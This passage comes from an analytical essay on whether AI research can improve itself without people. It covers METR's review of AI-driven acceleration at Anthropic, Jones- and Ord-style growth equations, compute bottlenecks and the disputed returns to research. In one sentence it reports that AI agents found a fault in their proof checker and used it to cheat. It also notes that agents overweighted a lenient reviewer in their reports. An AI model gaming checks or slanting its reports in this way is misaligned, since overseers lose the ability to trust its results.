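Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits surprisingly well, but staff reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

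An economist's objection cuts AI's share down. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but researchers also need computing power to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI raised research labour tenfold and nothing else changed, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If research compute also rose tenfold, progress would be 10 times as fast. A company whose researchers suddenly get far more done has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. When Tadepalli accounts for this added compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

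The chips could be credited partly to AI, since it made them worth buying, but people paid for them.

#### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions, to avoid helping other developers. That evidence included some of METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

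There are other reasons to treat METR's report with care. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic also invited METR to do the work, though METR took no payment beyond free use of the models. Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and says that Anthropic commissioned the report.

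METR's access also worked against Anthropic at times. In August the company published a document stating that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, the company wrote that the pace had plausibly more than doubled, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the figures in it, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That METR published this suggests it was not just trying to please Anthropic.

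Some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely, and AI probably caused a good part of it, though the public evidence is consistent with a share anywhere from under half to four fifths. This evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear whether the findings apply to more complex work.

But a speed-up is a poor measure of independence, because a tool can make people much faster and still need them. If research at Anthropic really goes ten times as fast, the work people still do at their old speed used to take no more than a tenth of the total time. That work may include choosing the question and judging the answer. On the second reading, technology was not acting alone in late 2026, even at the company where it seems to have done the most.

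### What is the "self" that improves?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. If it is the model, there is very little self-improvement, because a separate training process makes each new Claude. If it also includes the training programs, the data, the chips and the staff, then Anthropic is what improves itself, and companies have been doing that for centuries. In the second reading, the self falls between these two and includes everything at the company except the people.

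To see what would have to replace them, Salvaggio turns to a technical paper from July 2026, which treats every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". The six steps can be examined in the same way. In the example about easy and hard texts, a computer could train one model on texts in order of difficulty and another on the same texts shuffled, then keep whichever predicts new text better. The prediction score would replace the researcher's judgment about which order works better. There is no comparably good score for judging whether the order of the texts was worth studying.

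Without a good signal, a self-improvement loop can amplify its own output. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound circulates until only a howl is left. In January 2026, the computer scientist Hector Zenil argued more formally that a model trained on its own output deteriorates without outside correction.

Suppose a fact turns up in one of every thousand texts that a model writes, and its successor trains on a thousand of those texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. If so, the successor never learns it and can't pass it on, so the fact is permanently lost. Mistakes, meanwhile, accumulate, because each generation adds a few of its own and nothing corrects the earlier ones.

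This is a strong argument against training a model on everything it writes, which AI companies mostly avoid. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes all the answers, but a checker adds outside information by selecting which ones to keep. This meets Zenil's requirement as long as the checker is good. The information has to come from outside the model, but not necessarily from a person.

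An October 2026 paper compares the problem to synthesising life from working parts. Biologists can make membranes, assemble long stretches of DNA and get a cell's machinery to produce proteins in a test tube, but making all of this work together as a cell that maintains itself is much harder. Similarly, in the NeurIPS study, the AI reviewers could find the faults and the agents could run the experiments, but combining the two mostly produced caveats.

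The comparison with a cell is less discouraging than it sounds, because people in an AI laboratory can do the steps that AI can't yet do while engineers automate the neighboring ones. A cell that is missing a part dies, since a biologist can't do the work of, say, a ribosome.

### Signals that need no person

People who expect the loop to close can point out that AI research already has plenty of outside signals that work without anybody watching. This was a large part of Patel's case. The signals differ in how much human work remains behind them:

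| Signal | What it settles without a person | What people usually still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a proof is valid | An exact statement of a theorem worth proving |
| Software tests | Whether a program gives the expected results | The tests, and what to expect |
| Prediction loss | Whether a model predicts new text better | The text |
| Training time | Whether a new method reaches a set score sooner | The score to reach |

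The reply works best for proofs. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a checker can run a million times overnight. But the checker has to be free of faults, and agents at that simulated mathematics conference found a fault in theirs and used it to cheat.

Training time is nearly as good a measure, since it is hard to dispute. Kirgis and colleagues mention that agents have beaten the human baseline in a well-known contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. They list similar successes in using weak models to train stronger ones and in improving the tools that automated researchers use. In all of these cases, people had chosen the measure beforehand. People also have to decide whether a trick that works on a small model is worth an expensive test on a large one, although a company could automate much of that by trying everything at several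 sizes.

Tests and prediction loss depend on people more than they appear to. An AI can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood what a program is for, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and the program will pass. Prediction loss corrects a model because the text it has to predict is mostly human writing. If AI wrote the text instead, a better score would only show that one AI had become better at predicting another, and Zenil's problem would return.

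Companies could use another AI to judge whole pieces of research. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, they could use the reviewer's verdicts as rewards to train AI to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues found some encouraging but limited evidence that AI can judge research. Their agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft through about fifteen rounds of revision, and the human graders agreed with it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have agreed with them. The agents also had access to a more lenient outside reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts, and they gave its opinion too much weight in their final reports. Human researchers make this mistake too, but they usually have a colleague who points it out.

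A better test would be to give the AI reviewer a mix of strong and weak papers and check whether it could tell them apart before their importance became known. If it could, it would replace much of the judgement people now supply at the fifth step, and some at the first, since a reviewer that can rate finished papers might learn to rate proposals.

Companies can already use sales figures as a signal for what to build next. A program could read those figures and order more of whatever customers pay for, with no manager involved. But the figures come from millions of people deciding whether a model was useful to them, so people would still be judging the results, as customers rather than researchers.

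## If machines closed the loop, would progress run away?

Suppose AI took over everything that people still do in AI research, from choosing the questions to deciding what to build. Progress would no longer wait for people, but it might slow down anyway, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The outcome would depend on whether the extra research was enough to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Economists have an equation for this, and people on both sides of the argument use versions of it.

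### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how technology advances:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ allows for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas, because some of them repeat one another's work.
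- β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If it is above zero, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year.

With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore slows down. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had too.

AI is different from most technologies because it can supply the labour itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord explains how recent models use this fact. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI work each chip can do. AI labour is then computing power times efficiency, or L = C × A, so a company that doubles the efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

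dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β and k = δ × C^λ

The exponent r is the returns parameter. Each time A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the growing difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth keeps speeding up if λ is larger than β (r above 1), keeps slowing down if λ is smaller (r below 1), and is exponential if they are equal (r = 1).

Small differences in r eventually matter enormously. Starting from A = 1, with k = 1 per year, A reaches these levels:

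| Years | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.9 | 15 | 49 | 2.56 million |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

After one year, someone with noisy measurements could hardly tell the three curves apart. After four years, the curve with r = 1.25 has reached infinity, a singularity in the mathematical sense, while capability at r = 0.75 is only 16 times its starting level.

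A larger fixed stock of chips would raise k but not r. It could therefore bring an explosion sooner but could not turn slowing growth into one. If λ were 0.5, for example, four times as many chips would double k, and the infinity would come after two years instead of four.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation might fit well for a time, perhaps while A grows by many orders of magnitude, and then stop fitting.

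In this model, only the amount of AI labour explodes. When A reaches 16, a company can run sixteen AI researchers where it used to run one, but each is as clever as before. In Bostrom's terms, this could produce a collective or speed superintelligence but not a quality one. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do so if it helped more. That seems reasonable, but there is still no equation for intelligence itself. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is about smarter designers, could be false even if r is above 1.

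### How short can a cycle get?

Ord shows that growth faster than exponential doesn't always reach infinity on a definite date, although it does in equations of the form A^r. His *blow-up condition* is that the times taken by all the successive gains add up to a finite total. If they do, A reaches infinity when that time has passed. At r = 1.25, for example, the first doubling takes nearly eight months and each later one takes 84 per cent as long as the one before, so all of them together take four years.

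Now suppose dA/dt = A × log A. Each doubling is still quicker than the last, but the times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite total, so A never becomes infinite. Starting from A = 2, it takes 2.3 years to reach about a thousand and 4.6 years to reach about 10^30. Kurzweil thought this equation more plausible than one in which A becomes infinite, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

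Ord's more important point is that research improves AI in steps, not continuously. A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. The time this takes is called the generation time.

If the first cycle takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before (6 months, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many cycles fit into two years. Even if each cycle added the same small amount, the total would become infinite by the end of the second year.

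Suppose the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but no cycle can take less than 3 months. Four cycles then fit into the first two years, and four into each year after that. If each cycle doubles capability, it would reach 16 times its starting level after two years and grow another 16-fold every year. That is very fast, but it is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

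A mathematical singularity depends much more on how fast the cycles shorten than on how much each one achieves. Even cycles that shrink towards zero can do so too slowly. If they last 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), infinitely many of them won't fit into any finite time.

Ord thinks there is probably a limit to how short each round of improvement can get. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips could take decades. The fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. So he finds it plausible that progress would speed up while machines replaced people in the loop, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off.

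Adding researchers wouldn't remove the limit on how fast AI can improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. The number measures how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, relative to how fast research gets harder. If it is above 1, gains lead to larger gains. But however much research a company does, a gain can multiply by no more than this number per cycle. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is 2.25 times a year.

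Burtsev adds that research might reach other limits first, because researchers can do only so much in parallel and have to coordinate. Jones's λ is a mild version of this constraint. At λ = 0.5, a million AI researchers still do a thousand times as much as one. But if two experiments take three months each and the second depends on the result of the first, a million researchers will need six months to do both, just as one would.

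Progress could still be fast even if no quantity goes to infinity. As Ord points out, AI might simply make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, which would give us a decade of progress every year. That could be enough for a leap to superhuman intelligence.

### Why fast growth might not last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing fast for long enough to become superhuman. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim as strong as this needs equally strong evidence.

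He uses world population as an example of how growth curves mislead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that if the population kept growing as it had been, it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow down as well, because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that AIs doing research would have the same trouble, since the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it.

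That is probably right, but β already accounts for it. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, ideas get steadily harder to find and r is still 1.25. To rule out an explosion this way, Thorstad would have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour can compensate.

Bottlenecks are a bigger problem for the model, because they can change r along the way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bottleneck could turn an explosion into a short spurt. Suppose training an AI system takes two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the cost of that process twice might cut the total from 100 to 75 and then to 62.5, but further improvements could never bring it below 50. Progress would look rapid until that process cost almost nothing, and then it would stall unless AI learned to improve the other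 one too.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of winning. Ord notes that the same chess programs have improved linearly in rating points but exponentially in odds. Thorstad can fairly reply that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to say which scale matters for designing AI.

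Thorstad's best argument is that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when nearly all the easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics, since no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will blow up. Such a measurement can't rule it out either, because growth could speed up again later.

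### With the same chips

On the third reading of "technology alone", progress has to speed up without a growing supply of anything from outside. Cunningham and colleagues study almost exactly this. Their "self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Using rough estimates, we can follow the loop round once:

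1. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research effort (people and chips) has also roughly tripled. So doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 4.5 points.
3. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points have to bring about more than a doubling of research effort. That works out at roughly 15 per cent per point.

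Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model increased its research effort by at least 15 per cent.

The best estimate so far is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

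Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate these gains and research takes chips as well as labour. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, research labour has an exponent of 0.55, so four times as much labour on the same chips would yield only 2.1 times as much research, or about 5 per cent per point.

If AI did all the work and labour were all that mattered, doubling its efficiency would double the research. The third step would then balance exactly, and the outcome would depend only on the first. On these figures, the loop would be on the borderline, with r at 1.

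Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has been growing. If so, better software might be enough by itself to sustain runaway progress.

They measure research effort by the number of human researchers, and this choice matters a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have been doubling or tripling each year, while the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples while staff double, the return to research is about 1.6, well above the borderline of 1. Measured against the chips instead, it is about 0.9, and progress would gradually fizzle out. (One newer estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put the return well above 1 either way.)

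So it matters whether researchers could keep making progress without more chips. If a hundred AI researchers share enough chips for ten experiments a week, another hundred might choose better experiments, but they can't run more of them. With an exponent of 0.55 for labour and a fixed supply of chips, the return to research would have to be above 1.8, not just above 1, for progress to run away. Better algorithms might partly offset the shortage of chips by reducing the computation each experiment needs.

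In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of an economic model, with conflicting results.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered support for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

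These statements fit together because most research compute doesn't go into final training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. So Kaplan's account supports Eth and Davidson's view that most of the improvement can come from software. But it doesn't show that researchers could have made those software improvements with a fixed supply of chips, because companies kept buying more.

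Some better algorithms may also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could invent algorithms that nobody had the computing power to use. Kaplan's figures make this extreme case less likely, since Claude kept improving without enormous training runs.

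Companies plan to keep buying chips. A more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips, which help to produce the next model. This economic loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone were too weak. But it wouldn't satisfy the third reading unless AI also took over the factories and power stations. It is also slower than the software loop, and people can obstruct it. Local opposition helped to stop at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

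### Seven things that could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles on the way from AGI to superintelligence, with something that might counter each:

| Obstacle | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | AI-generated data, simulations, methods that need less data |
| Costs, chips and energy needs grow too fast | Income from AI, better efficiency, more construction |
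| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | A new approach, which AI might help to find |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers with better hypotheses, who need fewer experiments |
| AI can't form new concepts | Larger groups of AIs, or learning from direct experience |
| Nobody can test superhuman abilities fast enough | AI that writes and scores the tests |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Competition between companies and between countries |

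They don't claim to know which of these would slow progress and which would stop it. A shortage of data could do either. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, because each game showed it which moves worked. Whether a company can make more good data by buying more computing power depends on having a similar way to test what works.

Genewein and colleagues worry less about research getting harder than about other obstacles to runaway progress, and think it may slow progress only slightly. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many extra people takes years. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months.

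Much of that tenfold growth, however, comes from outside the loop. Genewein and colleagues get it by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down. On the third reading, only the factor for algorithms counts, and an eighteenfold increase would take 2.6 years. But AI research has been getting harder much faster than chip design did. If research effort has had to triple every year to keep progress steady, the growing difficulty will use up an eighteenfold increase in the same 2.6 years, which is the borderline case again.

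They also reply to the optimists that some things take time no matter how many researchers there are. Even digital researchers who think at superhuman speed have to wait for the results of large experiments, and nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips indefinitely. In Ord's terms, these are reasons to expect a minimum generation time.

### The number in dispute

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. He refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but its figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply a gap of less than a factor of two.

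If the other figures stay the same, Naam's range means that each point of capability adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research productivity. Sixteen points would then have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times. This is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects far more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

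Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration, but there has been some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of it in three of four measures of capability, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI attributed the change in its measures to reasoning models. A new method like that can speed up progress once without making it keep accelerating.

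So the speed of progress can't settle the disagreement. Burtsev points out that a company can improve quickly just by spending more, even if each gain contributes less to the next. A loop that has just become self-sustaining may also look like ordinary progress.

The two sides disagree about how much a given gain in AI capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms when the number of chips stays the same. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the economics paper, call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. If the effect is as weak as Naam thinks, progress will depend on more chips and money, but if it stays above the threshold, AI progress could keep speeding up without them.

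It also seems to be rising. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity in the spring, and by the autumn staff were informally reporting about twelvefold. Taken literally, that is a threefold gain in about half a year, which would exceed 15 per cent per point if the company's models had improved by fewer than eight points in that time. These are weak figures from different groups of staff, and they measure labour without allowing for chips. But they show that an average since early 2025 could be misleading, because the effect of the latest improvement is what matters.

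Measuring one company could be misleading as well, because companies learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and in each a gain leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But if each gain also leads to one 0.4 times as large at the other company, the total is 1.1, and the two together are above Burtsev's threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would add nearly as much progress as doubling both, a fixed supply of chips need not slow the loop. If it would add hardly any, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time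 waiting for computing power.
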